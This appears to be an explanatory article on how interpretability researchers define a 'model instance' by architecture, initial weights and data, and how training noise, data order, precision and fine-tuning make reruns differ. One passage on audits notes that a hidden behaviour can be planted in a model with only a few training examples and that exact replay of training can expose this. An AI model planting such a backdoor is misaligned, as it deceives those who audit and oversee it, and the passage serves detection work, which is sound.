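# Model instances: architecture, initial parameters and training data, and what counts as the same model across training runs

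## What a model instance is and why interpretability needs the idea

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's output by working out what its internal parts do. Researchers usually study one network at a time. A model instance is one such network, identified by its architecture, the parameters it started with and the data it learned from. The definition comes from the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, who needed it to ask which other networks should also have a mechanism that a researcher finds in one network. The field had treated that question only in passing.

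### How a network comes to be

A network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has, their number and width, and how they connect. Most current language models share one broad architecture, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, a step called attention, and then updates each token's list separately.

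Several attention heads compute attention in parallel. At each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head adds to the current token's numbers. Over training, one head may come to draw mostly on the previous token, and another on the noun that an adjective modifies.

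A network's architecture determines how many parameters, or weights, it has, but not the values of these adjustable numbers. Before training, a program sets them at random, which is called initialisation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained Google's language model BERT in *The MultiBERTs*, drawing the starting weights from a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the tails cut off. A computer draws random numbers using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, and so the same starting weights.

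At each training step, the network predicts tokens in a batch of text, a formula scores the error (the loss), and an optimiser shifts every weight a little to lower the loss. Pythia is a suite of English language models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training. Each step of a Pythia run uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a full run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. All the text comes from a collection of documents called the Pile. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, before any learning, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every thousand steps after that. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to see how much chance matters. The new runs kept the code, hyperparameters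 and source data but used different seeds.

### What a mechanistic claim looks like

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* contains an invented example that shows the usual form of an interpretability claim. Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the suite, has six layers with four heads each. When a network processes "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", it helps to link "quick" and "brown" to "fox", and "lazy" to "dog". Suppose a researcher tests the heads one by one, by switching them off (ablation) and checking what information their output carries (probing), and concludes that two of them do this. The researcher then publishes a paper reporting two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, [L4, H1] and [L4, H2], which are heads 1 and 2 in layer 4.

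*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero. Earlier research on this network had identified heads 0:1 and 0:4 as previous-token heads, which draw on the token just before, and heads 1:6 and 1:7 as induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred. For example, if "the cat" came up earlier, an induction head makes "cat" more likely after a second "the". Those four labels describe one training run. Wang and colleagues also trained three more networks with different starting weights and a different order of batches. Their maps of how the heads jointly respond to different kinds of token were very similar in all four networks, but this similarity alone does not show whether the four labels also apply to the other three.

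### The definition and how it counts

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance, m_{A,θ,D}, as a system with a particular architecture A, initial parameters θ and training dataset D. Changing any of the three gives a different instance.

Trott's θ is easy to misread. It means the weights before the first training step, but machine learning papers commonly use θ for a network's current weights, which in a finished network are the trained ones. If θ_0 is the weights before training and θ_T the weights after T steps, Trott's θ is θ_0, while an interpretability researcher studies θ_T. Under Trott's definition, a Pythia run with 154 checkpoints is one instance that a researcher can follow from step 0 to the end, as Trott does with instances in his own experiments. If θ meant the current weights, the run would contain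 154 instances.

Four small cases show how the triple counts. Each starts from the same finished run of Pythia-14M.

| Change | A | θ_0 | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new seed for the starting weights | same | different | same | a second instance |
| The same starting weights, another dataset | same | same | different | a second instance |
| Wider layers | different | different | same | a second instance |
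| An exact copy of the weight file | same | same | same | still one instance |

Widening a network necessarily changes both its architecture and its initial parameters θ_0, because a wider network has more parameters and so needs more starting values. Copies of a weights file, by contrast, are all the same instance. If fifty laboratories download the same Pythia weights and all find noun phrase heads in layer 4, they have checked one another's methods but studied only one instance.

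The triple also distinguishes instances without measuring how much they differ. Deleting a single document from the Pile gives a different instance under the definition, and so does replacing the whole collection with Chinese newspapers, because both change D. Trott does speak of "minimally different" instances, such as two seeds of one architecture trained on the same data, but that idea of distance is an addition to the definition. He also allows that the definition could be extended with further terms, such as the prompt a researcher uses.

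### Running copies and product names

People who write about chatbots use "instance" differently, to mean a running copy of the system. Philosophers who ask whether such systems have minds have had to distinguish several uses of the word to say which thing the mind would belong to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the main candidates, following a taxonomy by David Chalmers. The model is the abstract function that an architecture and its weights define. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running that model for a time. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, which may move between machines, with one exchange running in New York and the next in Texas. A thread is a chain of virtual instances that successively carry on the same conversation, for example when a provider switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway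 through.

If a million people talk to the same weights, there are a million virtual instances but one model instance in Trott's sense. His term is closest to what Beckmann and Butlin call the model, but they identify a model by its current weights, while he identifies it by its initial parameters and training data. No usage is standard yet. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) complain that much of the literature presupposes an account of identity but lacks a framework for counting these systems, and they propose four levels of analysis modelled on software.

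A product name does not reliably identify a model instance. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that ChatGPT changes regularly, sometimes without notice, and that the single label GPT-4o has covered three dated versions. Between March and June 2023, performance on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same name. ChatGPT also combines the language model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and an outsider cannot tell which component produced a given behaviour. A finding about "ChatGPT" therefore cannot be tied to a definite A, θ_0 or D.

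Open weights solve part of this. Anyone who has downloaded a weight file can keep that version for good and say exactly which network a finding concerns. But the file supplies A and θ_T, while an instance is defined by A, θ_0 and D. Few developers publish θ_0 and D. Pythia is an exception, since its data are public and its step-0 checkpoint is θ_0. For many other open models, a researcher can identify the instance without knowing θ_0 or D, which is enough to report a result but a weak basis for predicting where else it will hold.

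### One case or a general law

Philosophers of science have two terms for what a researcher may want from such a result. Idiographic research describes a single case, as a clinician does when writing up one patient. Nomothetic research looks for laws that hold across cases, as a psychologist does when testing two hundred students to learn about human memory. The statement about heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 is complete for an idiographic purpose. The researcher has mapped a circuit (a set of parts that together perform some function) in one network and doesn't need to make claims about any other.

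Trott holds that interpretability is mostly nomothetic, meaning that it seeks general laws. He cites an early, influential 2020 essay in which Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table" of features that would recur across models. If this turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, the field would need to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Developers have kept changing their models, so if each finding holds only for the network it came from, researchers will have to start again with every new network.

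Researchers might avoid the problem by automating the search for circuits. With good enough software, they could find the circuits in each new network directly instead of inferring them from old ones. Trott replies that they would then have a great many results on individual instances and would still need terms for saying which are alike, and in what respect. This seems right for science, but it matters less to an auditor who wants to know whether one deployed model contains one dangerous mechanism. The auditor needs only an idiographic answer, one about that particular model, and a fresh search would be enough to provide it.

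Some claims sound general but need only one instance to support them. Michaelov and colleagues separate existence proofs from claims meant to generalise. For example, one network that tracks noun phrases with two heads is enough to show that a transformer can do so. But to show that transformers in general track noun phrases this way, a researcher must first say which unexamined networks the claim covers, and then provide evidence about them.

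Statisticians call this set a reference class, and choosing one is a familiar problem. The estimated chance that an aircraft will crash depends on whether one counts all aircraft, all aircraft of that make, or only those of its airline, and the aircraft belongs to all three sets. A single run of Pythia-14M likewise belongs to the classes of Pythia-14M runs, Pythia models, transformers trained on English, and language models in general. Noun phrase heads might appear in nearly all members of the first class and half of the last, and finding them in one run does not determine which class to use.

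The triple lets a researcher define the class explicitly. "All networks with this A and this D, whatever their θ_0" is a definite set, and generalising to it is much safer than generalising to "language models". Trott uses a class of this kind as his test case, different seeds of four Pythia sizes trained on the same data, and calls it arguably the simplest possible population. He offers no rule for choosing wider classes, and he doubts that anyone yet knows what a representative sample of language models would be. The models available for study exist because a company or research group had a use for them, so they are not a random sample of the models that could exist. Cognitive science has a similar problem, because its human subjects have disproportionately been English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

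The worry about single networks predates Trott's terms. By 2021 researchers had written thousands of papers on BERT, mostly using a few published checkpoints because training a new one was expensive. Each rerun by Sellam and colleagues took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Sellam and colleagues objected that the results in such papers apply to an artifact, the set of weights tested, while readers draw conclusions about the procedure that produced it, which consists of the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. In Trott's notation, an artifact comes from one θ_0, while a procedure contains only the rule for drawing θ_0 and so corresponds to a family of instances.

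To show the difference, Sellam and colleagues ran the procedure 25 times, with new starting weights and a new shuffling of the data each time. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25. It beat all of them on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, and did worse on a test of answering questions about a passage. Someone who had only the original checkpoint would have attributed both results to BERT's design. Some of the gap may come from small differences in the training set-up, as Sellam and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random starting weights and data order. It does show that we can learn little from a single checkpoint about which of its scores are typical.

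The same problem is more acute in interpretability, which makes claims about parts of a network as well as its scores. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease, and argues that nobody should treat its circuits as a definitive account of the disease until they recur in models trained from several random initialisations.

### Why a head's number does not carry over

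Return to [L4, H1] and [L4, H2], and suppose someone retrains Pythia-14M with a new seed. Part of the claim cannot survive, and the reason lies in how a transformer combines its heads. As Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out, the output of an attention layer is a sum with one term per head. For a layer with four heads and input X,

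output(X) = head_1(X) + head_2(X) + head_3(X) + head_4(X).

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping the weights of heads 1 and 4 doesn't change what the layer computes. Four heads can be ordered in 24 ways, so a network with six such layers has 24 to the sixth power, or about 191 million, weight files that differ in order but compute the same function. A head's number records where its weights sit in the file, so in Trott's words, head 2 is not "closer" to head 1 than head 4 is.

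Training does not give the heads' numbers a meaning. In standard practice, the starting weights of all the heads in a layer come from the same distribution, so at step 0 the heads differ only by chance. If we swap the starting weights of two heads and train on the same text in the same order, we get the same network with those two heads swapped, apart from rounding errors. The swapped start was as likely as the original. If the retrained Pythia-14M again has two noun phrase heads in layer 4, they are equally likely to be any of the six possible pairs of the layer's four heads. The chance that they are heads 1 and 2 is therefore one in six, no better than a random guess.

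Some modified architectures are exceptions. Trott mentions Topoformer, a transformer with a brain-like spatial organisation, in which position within a layer is meaningful. The layer number matters in any transformer, because layer 4 works on the output of earlier layers, and swapping two layers would normally change the function the model computes. A claim about layer 4 could therefore hold in the next run, but it may still fail. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models settle the meaning of ambiguous words, found that the layer holding the important heads varied markedly between seeds of Pythia-14M.

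To test the noun phrase claim on a second instance, researchers must therefore first drop its head numbers. The claim then becomes something like "a few heads, perhaps in the middle layers, attach modifiers to their nouns". Neuroscientists have long worked under the same constraint. No two brains are alike cell for cell, so they match cells by the genes they express, their connections or their firing patterns. Trott bases his proposal on this practice. He would compare heads by what they do, when they emerge and how they relate to other parts.

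## What the three-part definition leaves out

Two runs can share an architecture, initial parameters and a training dataset and still end with different weights. Anyone who compares heads across runs therefore needs to know what else the runs shared. A short formula for training shows where the items missing from the definition enter.

### Training as a repeated step

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training as one operation repeated T times:

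θ_T = 𝒯^T(θ_0; ξ)

𝒯 is a single training step, which slightly changes the weights, and the superscript T means the step is repeated T times. The training noise ξ is a list with one entry per step. Each entry covers whatever is random or uncontrolled at that step: which examples are in the batch, any random changes to those examples, and rounding differences in the hardware.

With the simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, one step is

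θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t g_t.

For each weight, the gradient g_t gives the rate at which the loss on the current batch would rise if that weight rose. The learning rate η_t sets how far the weights move. A and D affect the weights through g_t, which depends on the network's layout and on the text in the batch. But Trott's triple doesn't include the batch size, the learning rates, the rule for using the gradient, the number of steps T or the noise ξ.

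A model with a single weight shows how these omissions can change the result of training. The training data are two numbers, 1 and 3. The weight starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the average of the batch. With one number per batch, the weight goes to 0.5 and then 1.75 if 1 comes first, or to 1.5 and then 1.25 if 3 comes first. If both numbers form one batch, the weight takes a single step to 1. All three runs have the same A, θ_0 and D. In a model this simple the differences need not last, since more steps with a shrinking learning rate would bring every run close to 2. In real networks, which have many layers, the differences persist.

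### What A, θ_0 and D leave open

A network learns from text in a particular order, which the word "dataset" usually leaves out. The Pile is 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokenizer, more than a Pythia model is trained on, so the order determines which text is left out of training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every model in their suite on the same text in the same order. They also released a tool that rebuilds the exact contents of each batch, and urge anyone studying the effect of the data to use it.

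Training software also has to fit documents into sequences of fixed length, a step known as packing. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe this step for Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step. One random generator picks the source of the next document (web pages, code, mathematics), and others shuffle the documents within each source. The software joins the documents end to end, with a separator between them, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. A window can start in the middle of a document and hold pieces of several. With ordinary data loaders, the batch order also changes with the number of GPUs that share the work.

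Some runs also skip data. Open-1B's training software skipped ten steps after two batches produced unusually large gradients. BLOOM is another family of language models. When its training failed, BLOOM's developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the offending sequences. Biderman and colleagues point out that this created small, undocumented differences in the data the BLOOM models were trained on.

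The three-part definition leaves out numerical precision. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B using 8-bit integers for most multiplications, then trained a 16-bit version with the same architecture, recipe and batch order. After 400 billion tokens, the losses differed by about 0.2, and Open-1B's final loss was about 2.6.

Rounding can differ even at the same precision. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of pieces, and different hardware combines the pieces in different orders. Processors also differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply two numbers and add a third, and in whether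 they treat extremely small numbers as zero.

These differences affect what a model predicts. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two and kept everything else the same. Some of its next-token predictions changed before any training. The change affected 18 times as many tokens in a 4-bit number format as in a common 16-bit one, so the lower-precision formats now coming into use make the problem worse.

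The same seed gives the same random numbers only with the same generator. Donaghy and colleagues note that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Reporting "seed 42" therefore doesn't fix θ_0 for a reader with other hardware, though sharing a saved copy of the step-0 weights would.

Trott mentions prompts as a further term in a footnote, but they are not part of the training formula. A prompt affects what a researcher observes a finished network do, but it does not change θ_T. A claim that two heads track noun phrases may well hold for one kind of sentence and fail for another, so the report of the finding should include the prompts. If prompts were also part of the network's identity, one set of weights would count as a different instance for each text it could be given.

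### The two Pythia suites

EleutherAI trained its Pythia suite twice, keeping the model names and the data but changing the batch size for some models. In the first version, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters learned from batches of 4 million tokens, and the others from batches of 2 million. Biderman and colleagues were initially unsure whether the smaller batch would work at every model size. When they found that it did, they retrained the whole suite with it. Halving the batch gave the three models that had used the larger one twice as many updates for the same amount of text.

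They also changed the learning-rate schedule. In the original runs, the learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models and to a tenth of its peak for the rest. In the new runs, it fell to a tenth of its peak for every model. The new runs also used Flash Attention, a faster method that computes attention block by block, and added the early checkpoints. On March 31, 2023, the new weights replaced the old ones under the same names, and the old ones moved to a "v0" label. A finding about "Pythia-410M" from February 2023 is therefore about a network trained with twice the batch size of the one that now has that name.

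The old and new Pythia-410M have the same architecture and data source. The first release had no step-0 checkpoint, so we can't tell from its files whether both models started from the same θ_0. If they did, they are one instance by Trott's definition, despite their different batch sizes.

The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* reports that the retraining had no impact on benchmark performance, and Biderman and colleagues reran all their analyses on the new models. This is reassuring for anyone who uses Pythia to study benchmark scores, but it is weaker evidence for an interpretability researcher, because two networks can get the same score with different answers.

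### Measuring whether two runs end in the same place

To find out whether the omitted items matter, researchers need a way to compare two finished networks. One common measure is the loss barrier. Take two sets of trained weights, θ_T and θ′_T, and blend them, weight by weight, in proportions α and 1 − α. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves along the straight line from one network to the other. The barrier is the largest rise in loss on that line, above what one would get by blending the two networks' losses in the same proportions:

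barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ_T + (1−α)θ′_T) − αℓ(θ_T) − (1−α)ℓ(θ′_T)]

where ℓ is the loss. If the two networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.2 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.15, the rise at that point is 1.15 − 0.15 = 1. In practice researchers measure the loss at a few points on the line, and Kwok and colleagues use eleven.

If the barrier is near zero, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region of weight space, often called a basin. A high barrier means that the loss rises substantially along the straight line between them, though a curved path may avoid that rise, as earlier studies found for image networks trained from different starting weights. The barrier also doesn't show what the two networks do differently.

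Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used an earlier form of this measure, based on error rates, to test what happens when only the noise changes. They trained two copies of an untrained image classifier on the same images, but in a different order and with different random alterations, such as cropping. In every network except the smallest, the error along the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. The copies had the same A, θ_0 and source images, so those three items don't determine the basin.

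Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for k steps before splitting it into copies. Beyond a certain k, the copies always ended in the same basin. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, that point came 3% of the way through training. For the larger ResNet-50, trained on a much larger set of images, it came at 20%.

### How small a difference is enough

A new data order is a large change, since it affects every training step. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) gave each source of noise its own seed, except rounding noise, which has no seed. They switched rounding noise on and off in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of basic operations for neural networks. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Finally, they changed one weight before training by the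 smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Share of test images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alterations of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
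| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The rows are nearly the same. The networks were all about 90% accurate, yet any two of them gave different answers on about one image in ten, whether they had started from unrelated weights or from weights that differed in one digit. Similarly, pairs of small recurrent language models disagreed on 17.3% of their predictions with new starting weights and on 17.7% after the one-digit change. Only linear models, which have no hidden layers, did not diverge, as the one-weight example above would suggest.

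Summers and Dinneen conclude that the training process itself is unstable, and that any noise which alters the weights at all sets the instability off. Kwok and colleagues tested this idea under tighter control. Their experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a starting network θ_0.
2. Train it for t steps.
3. Make two copies, and add a small disturbance to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with identical noise: the same batches, the same alterations and the same rounding.
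5. Measure how far apart they are, for instance by the loss barrier.

Without the disturbance in the third step, the two copies end up identical, so any difference between them at the end comes from the disturbance alone. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights either in a random direction or along the gradient of one extra batch. They measured the size of each disturbance relative to that of the network's initial weights.

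For ResNet-20, disturbances of 0.01% at the start of training led to large barriers. Kwok and colleagues then applied that disturbance to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing one weight was enough. That change is well below the noise from hardware rounding. Yet under the three-part definition, changing one weight at step 0 makes a new instance because it changes θ_0, while a rounding difference that moves the weights further does not.

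The sensitivity fades quickly. The same disturbances did much less when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way into training, about 125 steps into a run of roughly 25,000. Halfway through, only disturbances as large as 10% of the initial weights produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using wider networks with fewer layers made training more stable, but even together these changes did not remove the barriers from disturbances at the start of training.

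Kwok and colleagues tested whether the barrier exists only because the two copies learned the same thing with their neurons in a different order. They searched for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together, and it didn't lower the barrier. A better search might have found one that does, but they think this unlikely, because the same kind of search does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, and because the copies' internal activity also differed.

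The studies seem to disagree about whether networks are especially sensitive to noise early in training. Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically before introducing noise, and accuracy varied almost as much when the noise began at epoch 50 of 500 as when it began at the start. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Networks in the same basin can answer individual questions differently, so noise that comes too late to move a network into another basin can still change its answers. The early steps seem to determine which basin the network ends up in, and the rest of training seems to determine its position within that basin.

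These experiments used small networks, mostly image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about Pythia. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. A disturbance of one part in 100,000 at step 2,000, followed by a short stretch of further training, changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, but accuracy was 56.0% with or without it. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed no answers. Across seeds and model sizes, sensitivity was concentrated in short windows of training and was not visible in the loss curve, which stayed smooth. The retrained Pythia models could therefore give many different answers, and perhaps use different mechanisms, even though their benchmark scores did not change.

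### Training that repeats bit for bit

If noise is the problem, developers could try to remove it. Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine in the same software environment, and reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. Most frameworks have a setting for determinism. The use of these terms is not standard, though. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for people who train models on its chips, uses "reproducible" for runs that follow the same course when the seed, settings, hardware and software are the same.

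Some large-scale training now uses deterministic methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese model's developers built deterministic versions of their basic operations with minimal loss of speed, partly because faults are easier to trace when a run can be repeated exactly. Making training reproducible across different hardware slows it more. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, the rounding method, the random generator and the sequence of training windows. Training took five to seven times as long as it did with ordinary optimised software, but anyone can take a published checkpoint, replay a step on a home computer and check that the result matches to the last bit.

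The extra time needed to make training exactly reproducible may fall. Rhyner and colleagues found that in a 4-bit format most sums are exact regardless of the order of addition, so their software only has to redo the others. In tests of 200 steps, it gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips. At the larger input sizes, it added between 12% and 61% to the time per step.

### A longer tuple or a distribution

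One way to repair the definition is to lengthen the triple until it determines θ_T, by adding the order and packing of the data, the optimiser and its settings, the number of steps, the precision, the software and the hardware. Open-1B shows that a developer can do this in full. An auditor would want this fuller definition because someone can plant a hidden behaviour in a model with only a few training examples, and a bit-for-bit replay would reveal a step that used undeclared data. It also allows controlled experiments. Kwok and colleagues could attribute a barrier to one weight only because everything else was the same.

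The longer tuple is a poor way to specify what a finding is about, though. Moving a training job from two GPUs to four would create a new instance. Any class of networks broad enough to be interesting would therefore have to cover different numbers of GPUs, although nobody expects a theory of noun phrase heads to include that detail. Repeating a run exactly also provides no more evidence about a mechanism than downloading the same file again. If the aim is only to identify a set of trained weights, a checksum of the file (a short code computed from its contents) is simpler than a description of how the weights were produced.

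The other fix keeps the three-part definition and accepts that it doesn't determine a single trained network. An instance then corresponds to a probability distribution over trained networks, and each run is one draw from it. The claim that "Pythia-14M has two noun phrase heads in layer 4" becomes a claim about how often such heads appear when someone repeats the training. The 100-run experiments suggest that a single run can be atypical in its details even when its accuracy is typical.

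To define a distribution, however, we have to specify what varies. It makes sense to treat rounding and data order as random, but the optimiser and batch size have no natural probability distribution. Someone has to choose them, so the triple needs at least one more entry, R, for the remaining training settings. The distribution is then p(θ_T | A, θ_0, D, R), with the noise ξ as its only source of randomness.

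Cost is another objection. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeated runs because training the whole suite with 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars. The later PolyPythias runs stop at 410 million parameters. For the largest models, people outside the developer may only ever see one draw. Researchers then have to treat the distribution as unknown, which seems better than assuming it has no spread.

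Summers and Dinneen found that fixing θ_0 and varying the rounding gave about as much spread in their networks as drawing new starting weights. If the same is true of attention heads in transformers, a rerun from the same θ_0 would be no closer to the original than a run from a different one, and there is little reason to include θ_0 in the definition but leave out the noise. Their evidence concerns accuracy and predictions in small networks, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of heads.

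The second repair, with R added, is better for most interpretability work. The triple and R then describe what someone set out to train, and θ_T belongs to a particular run, which a checksum can identify. The longer tuple is still better for audits and for experiments that change one thing at a time.

### A record to fill in

Either repair requires someone to record the details. The table below lists them, using Pythia-160M as an example. Most of the entries come from the configuration that Biderman and colleagues published.

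| Item | What to record | Example: Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Name and release | Version, download date and checksum of the weights | Current release, not v0 |
| Architecture (A) | Layers, heads, width | 12 layers of 12 heads, width 768 |
| Initial parameters (θ_0) | The saved starting weights, or the seed together with the generator and hardware | Step-0 checkpoint |
| Data (D) | Exact version, and how much of it the run read | The Pile without deduplication, 300 of 334 billion tokens |
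| Order and packing | Data seed, sequence length, any skipped batches | Public order shared by the whole suite, sequences of 2,048 tokens |
| Optimiser and schedule | Type, peak learning rate, how the rate changes | Adam, peak 0.0006, cosine-shaped fall to a tenth of the peak |
| Batch size and steps | Both numbers | 1,024 sequences, 143,000 steps |
| Precision | Number format used in training | 16-bit floating point |
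| Hardware and software | Chips, how the work was split, library versions | 32 A100 GPUs, GPT-NeoX library with Flash Attention |
| Checkpoint studied | Step number | 143,000 |
| Other runs | How many, and what differed between them | To be filled in for each study |
| Conditions of the analysis | Prompts, number format, chips and software | To be filled in for each study |

The release date matters even for small models, because EleutherAI replaced the weights behind the name Pythia-14M in February 2026. The last row is there because rounding also affects a trained network's outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs from identical inputs once the chip model, software versions, number format and split across GPUs were fixed. For most open-weight models, the rows for θ_0, the data and the recipe will stay largely empty, and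 without that information nobody can tell whether a second network is another draw from the same distribution.

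## When training continues from an existing model

Most language models in use were trained in more than one round. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a smaller dataset such as example conversations. Trott's definition can also describe the second round, where the initial parameters are the trained parameters from the first round instead of a random draw.

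### The nested triple

Let D_1 be the data for the base model and D_2 the data for fine-tuning. The two instances are

base model: (A, θ_0, D_1)

fine-tuned model: (A, θ_base, D_2)

where θ_base stands for the base model's trained weights. Those weights also depend on the remaining training settings R and the noise ξ, so the full history has two lines:

θ_base = Train(θ_0; A, D_1, R_1, ξ_1)

θ_tuned = Train(θ_base; A, D_2, R_2, ξ_2)

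*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also treats training as a function that takes starting weights and returns finished ones. Fine-tuning applies a second function to the output of the first.

When "the same model" is fine-tuned twice, both runs start from one weight file and share A, θ_0, D_1, R_1 and ξ_1. Because they share ξ_1, the random effects of data order and rounding in the base run are the same for both. If D_2 and R_2 also match, the runs differ only in ξ_2. Ten fine-tuned versions of one base model are therefore ten samples of the second stage but only one of the first, so they can't show whether a mechanism would appear again in a new base run.

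A common shortcut makes the second stage vary more than it seems to. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W_0 and learns a small correction to it:

W = W_0 + (α/r) P Q

P has only r columns and Q only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 weights and a rank r of 16, P and Q together have 64,000 weights, compared with 4 million in the full matrix. These weights are new parameters, so they need their own starting values. Two runs that load the same base file but use different seeds can therefore differ in some initial parameters as well as in data order.

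A checkpoint, such as Pythia's weights at step 80,000, can be described as a stage of its training run or as the initial parameters of a new instance that learns from the remaining text. Both descriptions lead to the same final weights, and the triple doesn't determine which to use. A workable convention is to start a new instance only where someone changes the data or the training recipe. Some cases remain borderline, such as a planned change in the mix of texts near the end of pre-training. Recording the whole chain back to the random initialization, with the step number, avoids having to decide them.

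### How far fine-tuning runs drift apart

Fine-tuning runs might end closer together than runs from random weights because they start from an organised network. Kwok and colleagues tested this with the same method of disturbing one of two copies. They trained ResNet-50 on one of two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned it on the other. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch. Copies that started from a finished checkpoint remained stable under much larger disturbances than those from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through training, which behaved more like new networks. Fine-tuning was also more stable when going from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to the 10 of CIFAR-10 than the reverse.

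Language models followed this pattern less closely. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints from a MultiBERT run at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps and fine-tuned each on five language tasks. Disturbances early in fine-tuning always did more damage than later ones, but longer pre-training did not reliably help. On two tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest loss barriers. It also had worse test accuracy on both than the earlier checkpoints, despite a lower loss. Kwok and colleagues suspect that it had fitted its original data so closely that it became brittle. They found the same tendency in OLMo, an open language model with billions of parameters, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems.

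Two models fine-tuned from the same heavily trained base therefore won't necessarily share a basin. The distance between their weights doesn't reliably show whether they do. In the image networks, larger distances went with higher barriers, but in the fine-tuned language models, distance and barrier height had little or no relation.

### Separating the effect of fine-tuning from noise

Researchers often study fine-tuning by model diffing, which means comparing a base model with one fine-tuned descendant and attributing the differences to the new training. Some of the differences may come from ξ_2 and would change in a second run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference comes from ξ_2.

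They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 900 examples of calling software functions, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained for 29 steps with LoRA and repeated the run with four different seeds. They then examined each model with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. They fed 500 passages of text to each model and recorded which features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22. The 10,000 strongest pairs form a graph of the model. The distance between two graphs is the number of pairs found in only one of them divided by the number found in at least one.

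Two reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, so about 180 of each graph's 10,000 pairs were missing from the other. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base, or about 300 pairs. They differed more from the base than the reruns did from each other, but comparing the base with only one fine-tuned model would have turned up many changed pairs that a second run would not reproduce.

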